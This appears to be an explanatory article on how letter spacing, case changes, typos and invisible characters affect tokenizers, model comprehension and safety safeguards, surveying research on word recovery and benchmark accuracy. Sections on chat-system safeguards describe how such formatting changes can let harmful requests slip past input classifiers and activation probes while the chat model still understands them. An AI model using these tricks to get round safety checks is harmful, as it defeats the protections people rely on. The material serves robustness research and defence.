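# Robustness of language-model safety to letter spacing, case changes and other text-formatting perturbations

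## What are text-formatting perturbations, and what in a chat system do they affect?

A text-formatting perturbation is a change to the surface of a text, such as its spacing, letter case, spelling or punctuation, meant to leave the meaning intact. Here is a harmless question in four versions:

- Clean: Why is my young dog running?
- Letter-spaced: W h y i s m y y o u n g d o g r u n n i n g ?
- Randomly capitalised: wHy is mY yOUng dog RuNnInG?
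- Misspelled: Why is my youneg dog runing?

A person reads all four as the same question, though the letter-spaced one takes a little longer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receives four different inputs, because it does not work on letters. This matters for safety because developers rely on language models, and on smaller programs attached to them, to recognise harmful requests. A safeguard that learned from ordinary text may miss a request it would otherwise catch if somebody changes its formatting.

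### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of one, taken from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the list, and the model then looks up a vector (a row of numbers learned in training) for each token and works with the vectors from then on. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or about three-quarters of a word.

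The most widely used way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, originally a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to language because translation systems of the time had room for only 30,000 to 50,000 words and failed on the rest. The procedure is short:

1. Write every word in a training text as single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word.
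2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs.
3. Fuse the most frequent pair into one new symbol, everywhere it occurs.
4. Repeat for as many merges as the designer has chosen.

On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merge joins "r" to the end-of-word mark. The second makes "lo", the third makes "low", and the fourth makes "er" at the end of a word. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges it has learned. It tokenizes "lower", which was not in the dictionary, as "low" and "er".

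So common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings, including most misspellings, remain in pieces. But a tokenizer built on web text full of the typo "teh" may well give it a token of its own, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Spaces matter for a separate reason: most tokenizers first split text at spaces and punctuation, and never merge across those splits. This is why "New York" cannot be one token, however often it appears. Putting a space between all the letters of a word therefore prevents them from merging with one another.

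The splits below are illustrative and leave out the spaces that many tokenizers attach to the front of a word.

| Version | Illustrative split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Why · is · my · young · dog · running · ? | 7 |
| Letter-spaced | W · h · y · i · s · m · y · y · o · u · n · g · d · o · g · r · u · n · n · i · n · g · ? | 23 |
| Randomly capitalised | w · Hy · is · m · Y · y · OU · ng · dog · Ru · N · n · In · G · ? | 15 |
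| Misspelled | Why · is · my · you · neg · dog · run · ing · ? | 9 |

Two examples in the table come from real tokenizers. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokenizers of several model families, including Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In lower case, "running" was one token, while "RuNnInG" split into the five pieces shown. "RUNNING" was one token in Gemma 2, two in Llama 3 and three in Mistral. The split of "youneg" into "you" and "neg" comes from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025).

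Changing a sentence's capitalisation can change many of its tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the Gemma 2 token numbers for "This is a string, or is it?" and for "this Is a sTRIng, or is It?". The original sentence takes ten tokens and the recapitalised one takes fourteen, including the marker that opens every text. Apart from that marker, the two sequences share only the tokens for "a", "or", the comma and the question mark.

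Even well-formed English has this problem in a mild form. Many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front, and for each of those in lower case, with an initial capital and in full capitals, so one word can have six entries. The model learns a separate vector for each. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, examined cl100k, an OpenAI vocabulary. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, it stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them in all six. When a form is missing, the tokenizer splits the word. For example, "together" is a single token after a space, but "to" plus "gether" without one. This duplication is a design choice. Land and Meister's scheme marks word boundaries and capitals with separate tokens, so that most forms of a word share one entry.

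A text's canonical tokenization is the standard split that a tokenizer produces for it. Researchers can also bypass the tokenizer's merges and feed the model every character as a separate token, which is called character-level tokenization. This resembles letter-spacing, but it changes only the split, whereas letter-spacing changes the text itself, which the tokenizer then splits as usual. Models often handle either change by rebuilding whole-word representations internally, a process that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, call word recovery.

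### Kinds of perturbation

What a perturbation does to word boundaries is a better guide to its severity than how odd it looks on the page.

| Kind | Example, from "young dog" | Word boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | y o u n g d o g; youngdog; yo ung dog | Destroyed, removed or moved |
| Case | YOUNG dOg | Kept |
| Spelling | youneg dgo | Kept, unless the typo hits a space |
| Punctuation | young, dog. | Mostly kept |
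| Look-alike characters | "young" with a Cyrillic "o" | Kept |
| Invisible characters | "young" with a zero-width space inside | Kept for the eye, often broken for the tokenizer |

Letter-spacing is a stronger perturbation when it also hides the boundaries between words. A wider gap between words than between letters keeps those boundaries visible. With the same single space between all letters, as in the dog question, the reader has to work out where "my" ends and "young" begins.

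Case changes can increase the number of tokens in a prompt, even though they add no letters or spaces. On prompts for one Qwen model, Dillitzer and colleagues measured 7.7% more tokens with everything in capitals and practically no change with everything in lower case. The count rose by 22.7% when they put the answer in capitals and alternated the case of everything around it.

Spelling errors insert, delete, substitute or reorder letters. They don't always change the number of tokens. Writing "weak" for "week", for example, replaces one familiar token with another, and the risk then is that the model may treat "weak" as the intended word.

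Look-alike characters (homoglyphs) are letters from other alphabets that look the same as the letters they replace but have different character codes. Other perturbations use invisible characters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one after each visible character. The text looked unchanged on the screen, but "the" became six tokens, with its three letters alternating with three noise tokens.

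Text-formatting perturbations do not include paraphrase, translation or ciphers. Paraphrase and translation replace the words, so a safeguard that fails on either may be handling meaning or a particular language poorly, rather than spelling. A cipher hides the words until someone applies a rule to recover them. The IBM catalogue *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which lists 68 perturbations in eleven families, also puts paraphrase and round-trip translation in a separate family. It needs a language model to produce them, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can space out or recapitalise a sentence.

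Perturbations meant to leave the meaning intact can still change it. For example, dropping the apostrophe from "we're" leaves "were". Tran had a language model judge whether pairs of clean and perturbed texts still meant the same. Changes to layout, equivalent conventions such as quotation marks, and padding at the edges passed every time, while word-level edits such as typos and split words passed 74% of the time. There were only six test texts, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a similar check on typing errors across three models, and the judge found the user's intent preserved in 94.6% of pairs.

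### One message through a chat system

Suppose somebody sends the misspelled dog question to a chatbot with a full set of safeguards. (Many systems have only some of them.)

The input classifier is the first component to read the user's message. It is a safety classifier, also called a guard model, which labels text safe or unsafe. Depending on the label, the system lets the message through, blocks it, or lets it through with a flag. Because the classifier is separate from the chat model, it may use a different tokenizer, which may split "youneg" into different tokens.

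Next, the chat model reads the message. Its own protection is safety training, in which the developer taught it to refuse harmful requests before the conversation began. This stage produces no separate warning, so the model's decision to answer or refuse shows only in its reply.

As a chat model processes a message, it computes a vector of internal activations for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors, rather than the text, as input. The main probe that David and colleagues tested, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, uses only the last-layer vector for the last token of the user's message. It classifies the user's intent as malicious or benign before the model replies. The team trained and tested it on 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the chat model has to compute the activations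 anyway.

Last, an output classifier reads the reply, sometimes together with the request, and determines whether the user sees it. Chat models mostly answer in ordinary spelling even when the request is oddly formatted, so the classifier often has clean text to work on, unless the reply copies the odd formatting.

A perturbation can therefore make one component fail without affecting another. If it garbles the request so badly that the chat model cannot interpret it either, the sender gains nothing. Safety is at risk when the chat model can still interpret the request but the safeguard cannot. In David and colleagues' examples with a few typing errors, the chat model's response was functionally unchanged and only the probe failed.

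### Accidents and evasion

Most perturbed text is sent without harmful intent. People make typing errors on phones, and they copy text from scanned documents in which software has misread letters or inserted stray spaces. Look-alike and invisible characters can also appear by accident when text moves between systems with different encodings.

How common this is remains poorly measured. The usual figure comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 look for errors in 500 real user inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Over 40% of the inputs had at least one problem. Later work, including David and colleagues', cites this as the share with typing or grammar errors, but it also includes inputs with unrelated content alongside the main question, so the share with typing or grammar errors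 may be lower. The figure also rests on one model's judgement of one small sample from the early years of chatbots. It is safe to say that errors are common, but not that 40% of messages contain typos.

Zhuo and colleagues distinguish sporadic, unintentional noise from adversarial noise, which is frequent and structured, such as a space or an invisible character after every letter. Deliberate perturbation is not always hostile. For example, they devised their invisible characters to protect online exams, so that a question pasted into a chatbot would be corrupted.

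When only a few characters in a message are changed, accidental errors look the same as deliberate ones. David and colleagues built their main test from errors that a hurried typist makes, about 3.3 changed characters per message, and they note that anyone could make the same changes on purpose, at no cost and without access to the model. A safeguard therefore has to work whether the typos are accidental or deliberate.

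### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a safeguard fails under a stated test. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the input classifier misses 10, a rate of 5%. The tester then perturbs the same requests and the classifier misses 60, a rate of 30%. If the chat model refuses 45 of those 60, only 15 requests end in a harmful answer, and the rate for the two safeguards together is 7.5%. The 30% and 7.5% figures are both correct but count different failures, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which failure the tester counted.

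Classifiers and probes usually need a second measure because they produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a message is flagged. A low threshold catches nearly all harmful messages but also flags harmless ones. The second measure, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, is the share of harmful messages flagged when the threshold is set to allow a chosen rate of false alarms. For example, if the threshold is set so that 10 of 1,000 harmless messages are flagged, the false positive rate is 1%. If 190 of 200 harmful messages are flagged at that threshold, the true positive rate is 95%; if only 170 are flagged after perturbation, it has dropped to 85%. The false positive rate has to be small because most traffic is harmless, and at a million harmless messages a day, even 1% means 10,000 false alarms.

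The measured effect of typing errors also depends on the false-positive rate allowed. At 1% false positives, typing errors reduced the share of malicious inputs that David and colleagues' probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share it missed rose more than fivefold. At 5% false positives, the share caught fell by only 2.8 percentage points, from 99.5% to 96.7%.

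## How does a language model recognise words whose letters are separated or altered?

When a language model receives "young" as five separate letters, its early layers usually rebuild something close to its ordinary representation of the word, which the later layers then use. The evidence for this is good where researchers split words artificially, but there is less evidence for text with real spaces typed between the letters.

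Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B, a model used in many of these experiments). Each token has a vector, called its hidden state, which starts as the token's entry in the vocabulary table. Each layer adds something to this vector. Most layers have two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, but only forwards. If "young" is split into letters, the "g" can take in information from the "y", "o", "u" and "n", but none of them can take in information from the "g". The second part, the feed-forward network, then transforms each position's vector separately. The pieces of a split word can therefore share information only through attention, and only the last piece can receive information from all the others.

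### The inner lexicon

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models have an inner lexicon, a store of whole words that goes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. The researchers first tested whether a model's hidden states distinguish words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words, keeping typical endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to separate the two groups based on the hidden state of the last piece. Its accuracy was near chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, so the difference depends on having a complete word and not just on pieces that often occur together.

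The next experiment tested whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. The team took words that are normally one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer they found the vocabulary entry closest to the hidden state of the last piece. By layer 15 it was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When they introduced a typo instead, the match rate peaked at about 40%, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer. Typos are probably harder because they change the letters themselves, while "ca" and "ts" still contain every letter of "cats" in order.

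A word that the tokenizer always splits has no vocabulary entry to compare with. To test such words, Kaplan and colleagues gave the model a new prompt asking it to repeat a word, and put the hidden state of the last piece where the word should have been. If the model wrote out the full word, that single vector must have contained it. This worked for 64% of words with vectors from the best layers, 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, it failed at every layer.

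Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the inner lexicon may lack these words. The vector may instead have held the word in a form that the repeat prompt could not bring out. The failure also does not show that the model misunderstood the word in its sentence, since later layers can still draw on the separate pieces.

### How the pieces come together

In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. Kaplan and colleagues found that the feed-forward networks add a vector resembling the whole word shortly before the word appears in the hidden state. To test whether these additions matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the additions that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. This reduced the share of words that the model recovered from 85%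 to 18%, while deleting the same number of additions at random had almost no effect.

The damage also made the model's answers less accurate. When asked for the capitals of countries, the model was right 95% of the time with the names intact and 88% of the time with the names split in two. Random deletions reduced the 88% to 74%, and deleting the additions that carried the country's name reduced it to 41%.

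Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, narrowed down where a model recognises split words. They measured success by comparing the hidden state at the last piece of a split word with the hidden state for the same word intact, both taken late in the network. This measure tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits that matched best, and 24% of the time among the fifth that matched worst.

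A model can fail to recognise a word split in a natural-looking place, yet recognise the same word split less naturally. "Ad" plus "vanced" worked almost as well as the unsplit "advanced", and the model predicted next words like "technology". With "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter then copied parts of the computation from a successful split into a failed one. For example, the model represents "poor" well when it is split into "po" and "or", but represents "error" badly when it is split into "err" and "or". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output at the second piece, in the model's second layer, moved the result 53% of the way to the word from the successful run. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with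 "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on which piece came before, and the feed-forward network combines that with the last piece.

This division of labour held in all twelve models tested. The number of layers needed depended on how a model encodes the position of each token. Models with rotary encoding, including Llama 2, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Words split into more pieces also took more layers. In Llama 2 7B, recognition was mostly complete by layer 2 for a word in two pieces and by layer 6 for a word in six, with the middle pieces passing information along. By layer 2, a simple probe ranked a successful two-piece split above a failed one 94% of the time, excluding intermediate cases.

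The two teams disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete look-up because the result improved smoothly as they turned the network's output up from zero to its normal strength. That test seems weaker than they suggest, because a retrieved vector added at half strength would also give a partial match. Kaplan and colleagues already call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word. The difference matters little for perturbed text, because on either account the model has to gather the pieces early and turn them into a word.

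### From single letters to a word

Splitting a word into two or three pieces is a mild change. Yang and colleagues went to the extreme of character-level tokenization and tested three chat models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. For each layer, numbered ℓ, they computed a recovery score:

1. At every character position, score all the tokens in the vocabulary against the hidden state and keep the top five.
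2. Pool these top fives over the whole text into one set, P(ℓ).
3. Collect the distinct tokens of the text's canonical tokenization into a set, T.
4. Divide the number of tokens that are in both sets by the number in T.

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

Take "my young dog", with every letter a separate token. T contains "my", "young" and "dog". At the start, the hidden state at the "g" of "young" is just the vector for the letter "g". In the early layers, attention brings in information from "y", "o", "u" and "n", and the feed-forward networks turn the mixture into something near the vector for "young". Once "young" is among the top five there, it counts as recovered. The token "you" may well turn up at the "u" along the way, but it is not in T and adds nothing to the score. If the model has recovered "my" and "young" by layer 5 but not yet "dog", then R(5) is 2/3, or 67%. Later layers can relate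 "young" to "dog" much as they would in the clean text. (The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.)

Because step 2 pools the whole text, a token could count as recovered even if it appeared in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each token's own letters. The scores fell slightly, but the pattern stayed the same.

The table gives the range over the four question sets. The recovery score is the highest that a model reached at any layer.

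| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy, canonical tokenization | Points lost, character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 80.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | 85.3–95.6% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | 73.9–88.6% | 30.8–35.8 |

### Does the model use the recovered word?

A high recovery score shows that a researcher can read the word off the hidden states, but the model might still answer the question from the letters without using the word, and produce it only as a by-product. Ruling this out requires interfering with the word and checking whether the answers get worse, which Yang and colleagues did in two ways.

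One was to remove the word from the hidden states. Let h be the hidden state at one of the word's letters, and w the direction that stands for the word, taken from the table the model uses to produce output. The intervention replaces h with

h − (h · w) w

If w has length one, this deletes the part of h that points along w and leaves the rest unchanged. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The team applied this at every letter of the word, from a chosen layer up to the last. Starting in the early layers, where words first become recoverable, reduced accuracy substantially. Starting in late layers had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the word by then. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable early on, yet removing them greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the others became recoverable later, when removing words changed little.

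In the other intervention, Yang and colleagues blocked the letters of each canonical token from attending to one another but left their attention to the rest of the text in place. Accuracy fell sharply when the block started in the early layers, and much less when it covered only later layers. A block confined to the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores.

A test on one sentence examined whether blocking attention among a word's letters simply breaks the model. Given "What is the capital of France?" as single characters, the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Blocking attention only among the letters of "France" reduced this to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still predicted capital cities but had lost the information about which country the question named.

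These interventions support a causal claim because changing something inside the model changes its answers. However, an intervention that starts earlier also covers more layers, so some of the extra damage may come from the amount of interference rather than its timing. Yang and colleagues report no control in which they remove a random direction, whereas Kaplan and colleagues included a random control for their deletions. In Qwen2.5-7B the input and output tables differ, so the direction removed is not quite the one the recovery score measures. The two teams used different methods on different models and reached the same conclusion, so the case that models rely on recovered words is strong, but it is less certain how much of their accuracy depends on this recovery.

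### Why some models cope better than others

A model's recovery score alone does not explain its robustness. Qwen2.5-7B had a lower recovery score than Llama-3.2-3B on every question set, but it lost at most 9.1 points, while Llama lost at least 30.8.

Timing explains part of the difference. Llama's best layer (see the table) comes late, after the stage at which removing words does the most harm, while Gemma recovers most words early. Size also matters. On the easier science questions, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, and the larger ones recovered more in the early layers. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost 35.8 points on the same questions, over five times as much as the Qwen model of that size. Mistral-7B is the hardest to explain, because it lost 58.4 points even though its recovery over the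 layers looked much like Qwen2.5-7B's.

The score may undercount what some models recover. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 86% for two-character tokens but 39% for tokens with five or more characters, while Gemma's score was about the same for both. Perhaps Qwen represents long words in a form that the vocabulary table does not match well, but nobody has tested this.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier measured the effect on answers more broadly in *Broken Tokens?*, using 20 benchmarks and unusual tokenizations that split the text randomly or into single characters. They report the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

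| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance dropped more when the text was split more finely, and the models that did better on normal text also held up better. However, the percentage of its score that a model keeps makes weaker models look more robust than they are, because guessing earns points in a multiple-choice test. OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% on the harder science questions, which mostly offer four answers. It kept 42% of its score, but 32.4% is not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

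Splitting text into single-character tokens can also improve accuracy. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters in words, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Splitting a word gives the model the individual letters, which a whole-word token doesn't show.

Zheng and colleagues also tested understanding separately from answering, using the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and its base version, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. Both models correctly repeated an unusually split word more than 90% of the time. But when they were asked which of two words was misspelled, one with a real misspelling and one spelled correctly but split unusually, both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models therefore recovered the word but still treated it as misspelled.

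Base models that received a request in single characters produced garbled text with doubled and swapped letters, as if continuing in the same style, whereas chat models answered in normal English. In a small Llama model, Zheng and colleagues traced this difference to the markers used in chat training to separate the user's turn from the reply. When they trained the model without the markers, the share of common English words in its replies fell from 79% to 7%. Models thus seem to learn to recover words during the original training on text, and to answer fluently during chat training. Whether chat training also extends refusals to oddly split requests is a separate question.

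### Misspelled and scrambled words

A typo usually introduces a wrong letter and also changes how the word is split into tokens. Tsuji and colleagues separated these effects in a task where the model had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For a misspelled input such as "you" plus "neg", they made a correctly spelled version with the same number of tokens, "y" plus "oung". They then looked for neurons (single units in the feed-forward networks) that were more active on the typo than on either the original input or the correctly spelled split version, and switched off the top 0.5%.

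In the smallest Gemma 2 model, switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons left it at 87%. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%. In the two larger models, accuracy on misspelled text fell by only three or four points. The neurons seem to process words and grammar in general, which also helps when a word contains an error, rather than act as a built-in spell-checker.

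In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". They then compared the model's hidden state at the scrambled word's last token with that of the intact word, on a scale where 1 means identical. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the match improved from layer to layer. It was nearly perfect by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the match for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers, which the researchers take to mean that the model had begun to treat them as different words.

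When Wei and colleagues replaced the surrounding words with underscores, the match changed surprisingly little. They conclude that models rely mainly on a word's form, whereas people use context when the form is not enough. This may be true only of long words, because all of theirs had at least ten letters, and a scrambled ten-letter word seldom resembles any other word. Scrambling the inner letters of a short word can produce a different word, as with "form" and "from". *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) tested such cases with BERT, an older language model, which almost always chose the right word from context. However, BERT can use the words on both sides, while a chat model has only the earlier ones available when it processes the scrambled word.

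### Spaces between letters

Yang and colleagues' character-level inputs keep the spaces between words as separate tokens, so the model can still detect where "young" ends and "dog" begins.

Typing spaces between letters also changes the letter tokens, since many tokenizers attach each space to the letter after it. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) shows this for "hello", which becomes five letter tokens, each marked as the start of a word. Like words with a space in front, these tokens have different vectors from their unmarked versions. The "advance" plus "d" example suggests why this could be a problem, since the model treated even an unmarked "d" as the start of something new. Letter-spaced text is therefore probably harder for a model than character-level tokenization, but this is an inference, because none of the studies of split words measured word recovery on letter-spaced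 text.

The available evidence comes from models' behaviour. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words at rates from none to every possible gap. In three model families, accuracy at comparing two documents fell at moderate rates and then partly recovered as the text approached full letter-spacing. They suggest that models process nearly normal text word by word and fully spaced text letter by letter, and that neither method suits a mixture of whole and broken words. Extra spaces between words had hardly any effect, which supports the view that breaking words up causes the harm.

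The two modes remain a hypothesis because the models were commercial and the team could not inspect their hidden states. The task also allows another explanation, since a model can find a missing line by matching strings of letters without recovering any words.

### Missing word boundaries

Uniform letter-spacing, as in "m y y o u n g d o g", also hides the boundaries between words. Attention among the letters of a word is crucial for recovering it, but nothing in the text marks which letters belong to the same word.

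At the highest setting in Tong and colleagues' experiment, single spaces separate both letters and words, so the word boundaries disappear. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved school maths problems in this form about as well as in clean text. How they did this is unknown. The prompt asked them to work step by step, so they may have begun by restating the problem in normal spelling, which would give them clean words to work from.

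Two studies of other kinds of model suggest that word boundaries matter. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, trained an older type of neural network with and without them. Leaving them out reduced performance by 2% to 28%, depending on the task, and automatically detected boundaries recovered part of the loss on two of three tasks. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) examined a model that has no fixed vocabulary and predicts where to divide the text. The model had learned to place a boundary just before every space, a shortcut that works on clean text but becomes a liability on perturbed text. In a letter-spaced sentence, it would put a boundary after every letter.

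### Changes of case

"RuNnInG" is split into "Ru", "N", "n", "In" and "G". To recognise it as "running", a model has to join these pieces and treat "N" and "n" as the same letter. The experiments on split words suggest that it joins the pieces in the early layers, as usual. This too is an inference, because no study here has measured recovery for mixed-case words.

Dillitzer and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2.5-7B and found that a phrase in alternating case drew 2.8 percentage points more attention than the same phrase in normal case, and a phrase in full capitals 2.1 points more. Accuracy fell with alternating case but tended to rise with full capitals, so more attention to a word does not show that the model has recognised it. They attribute the extra attention to the capitals themselves rather than to how the tokenizer splits the words, because it appeared with every tokenizer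 they tried. But all of those tokenizers split words in alternating case into more pieces, so the comparison does not separate the two causes. A control like Tsuji and colleagues', with lower-case words split into the same number of pieces, would separate them.

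## How much do comprehension and answer quality suffer?

A typing error in every tenth word lowers most models' scores by between a few points and about 17. Writing a whole message in lower case has almost no effect, while inserting meaningless characters after every letter can cut a good model's score from 96% to 2%. Scores fall because the text breaks into more tokens and because some of those tokens are wrong or meaningless. Most experiments mix these two effects together, but Zhuo and colleagues measured them separately, mostly on GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems.

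### Broken words without noise

To measure the effect of fragmentation alone, Zhuo and colleagues made every character in each problem a separate token and changed nothing else. The number in a model's name is how many billions of parameters (values learned in training) it has.

| Model | Normal tokens | Character-level | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 |
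| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |

Guessing explains little of these scores, because GSM8K answers are numbers rather than one of four options. Within Qwen3, the very large losses end somewhere between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a further eightfold increase in size reduces the loss by only about two points. Model family also matters, since Llama-3.1-70B lost slightly more than Qwen3-4B. In their answers, the models did not mention the unusual split or write the problem out again, which fits the evidence that they recover words inside the network.

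The gap between model families is wider on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.3 points with single-character tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 24.0 and OLMo-2-7B lost 29.1. But the order can change with the task. On Winograd problems, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen lost 26.6 points and Llama lost 13.0.

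### Noise between the letters

Added noise does far more harm. Zhuo and colleagues inserted one, two or three invisible characters, drawn at random from a set of 256, after every character of a problem. With three, noise makes up three quarters of the text. They ran each model with and without a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the thinking and non-thinking forms of the same DeepSeek model.

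| Model | Clean | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Qwen3-30B handled single-character tokens almost perfectly, so the noise caused nearly all of its loss here. With one inserted character, thinking raised the score of every model that supports it by 6 to 14 points. Llama-3.1-70B, which has no thinking mode, fell from 93.6% to 10.0%. The pattern was similar on 100 programming-contest problems. With three inserted characters, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8, and Qwen3-30B's score with thinking fell from 53.2 to 0.8.

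Perturbations do much more damage in longer inputs, so a model that can read a noisy sentence may still fail on a longer passage. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem. In clean text, the story made no difference. With one inserted character, Qwen3-30B without thinking scored 43.4% on the problem alone, 28.9% after a medium-length story and 5.2% after the longest story, which was only about 200 words. With thinking, the scores were 57.5%, 44.5% and 22.3%.

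Qwen3-30B did much better on a Chinese translation of the problems than on the English originals. The researchers say this is because one Chinese character carries more information than one letter, so the same insertion rule adds less noise per word. They also wrote their instructions to Qwen in Chinese throughout, which may have favoured the Chinese problems.

Regular noise lowers scores less than varied noise. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when every inserted character was the same and 2.2% when the characters came from the full set of 256. Varying the number of inserted characters also lowered the score. With an average of one per letter, the model scored 43.4% when the number was always one and 25.8% when it varied between none and two. With an average of two, varying the number made no such difference, but the scores were already close to zero.

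Visible noise was more harmful than invisible noise. A repeated asterisk did about as much damage as the full mix of invisible characters. Oddly, inserting one capital "A" after each character cut the score to 3.2%, lower than the score with two. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours, producing tokens that belonged to neither the word nor the noise. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced every character into its own token, which suggests that false merges can mislead a model more than splitting words into pieces does.

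### What the answers look like

A model may solve a noisy problem by first writing out a clean version. Zhuo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. A model that restores the text correctly answers three bolts, while one that changes "robe" to "robot" and "bolts" to "balls" answers two. A model can also calculate the answer without writing out a clean version. If the answer is right, the model has corrected the text silently, but if it is wrong, the model may have solved a different problem.

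The table shows how often each happened, and how many of the answers were right, for Qwen3-30B without thinking and with one inserted character. The instruction was to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem. The example was one problem already cleaned and solved.

| Rewriting in the answer | No help | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22.4% (93% right) | 82.2% (76% right) | 87.5% (85% right) |
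| Faulty | 44.9% (28% right) | 17.2% (28% right) | 12.4% (40% right) |
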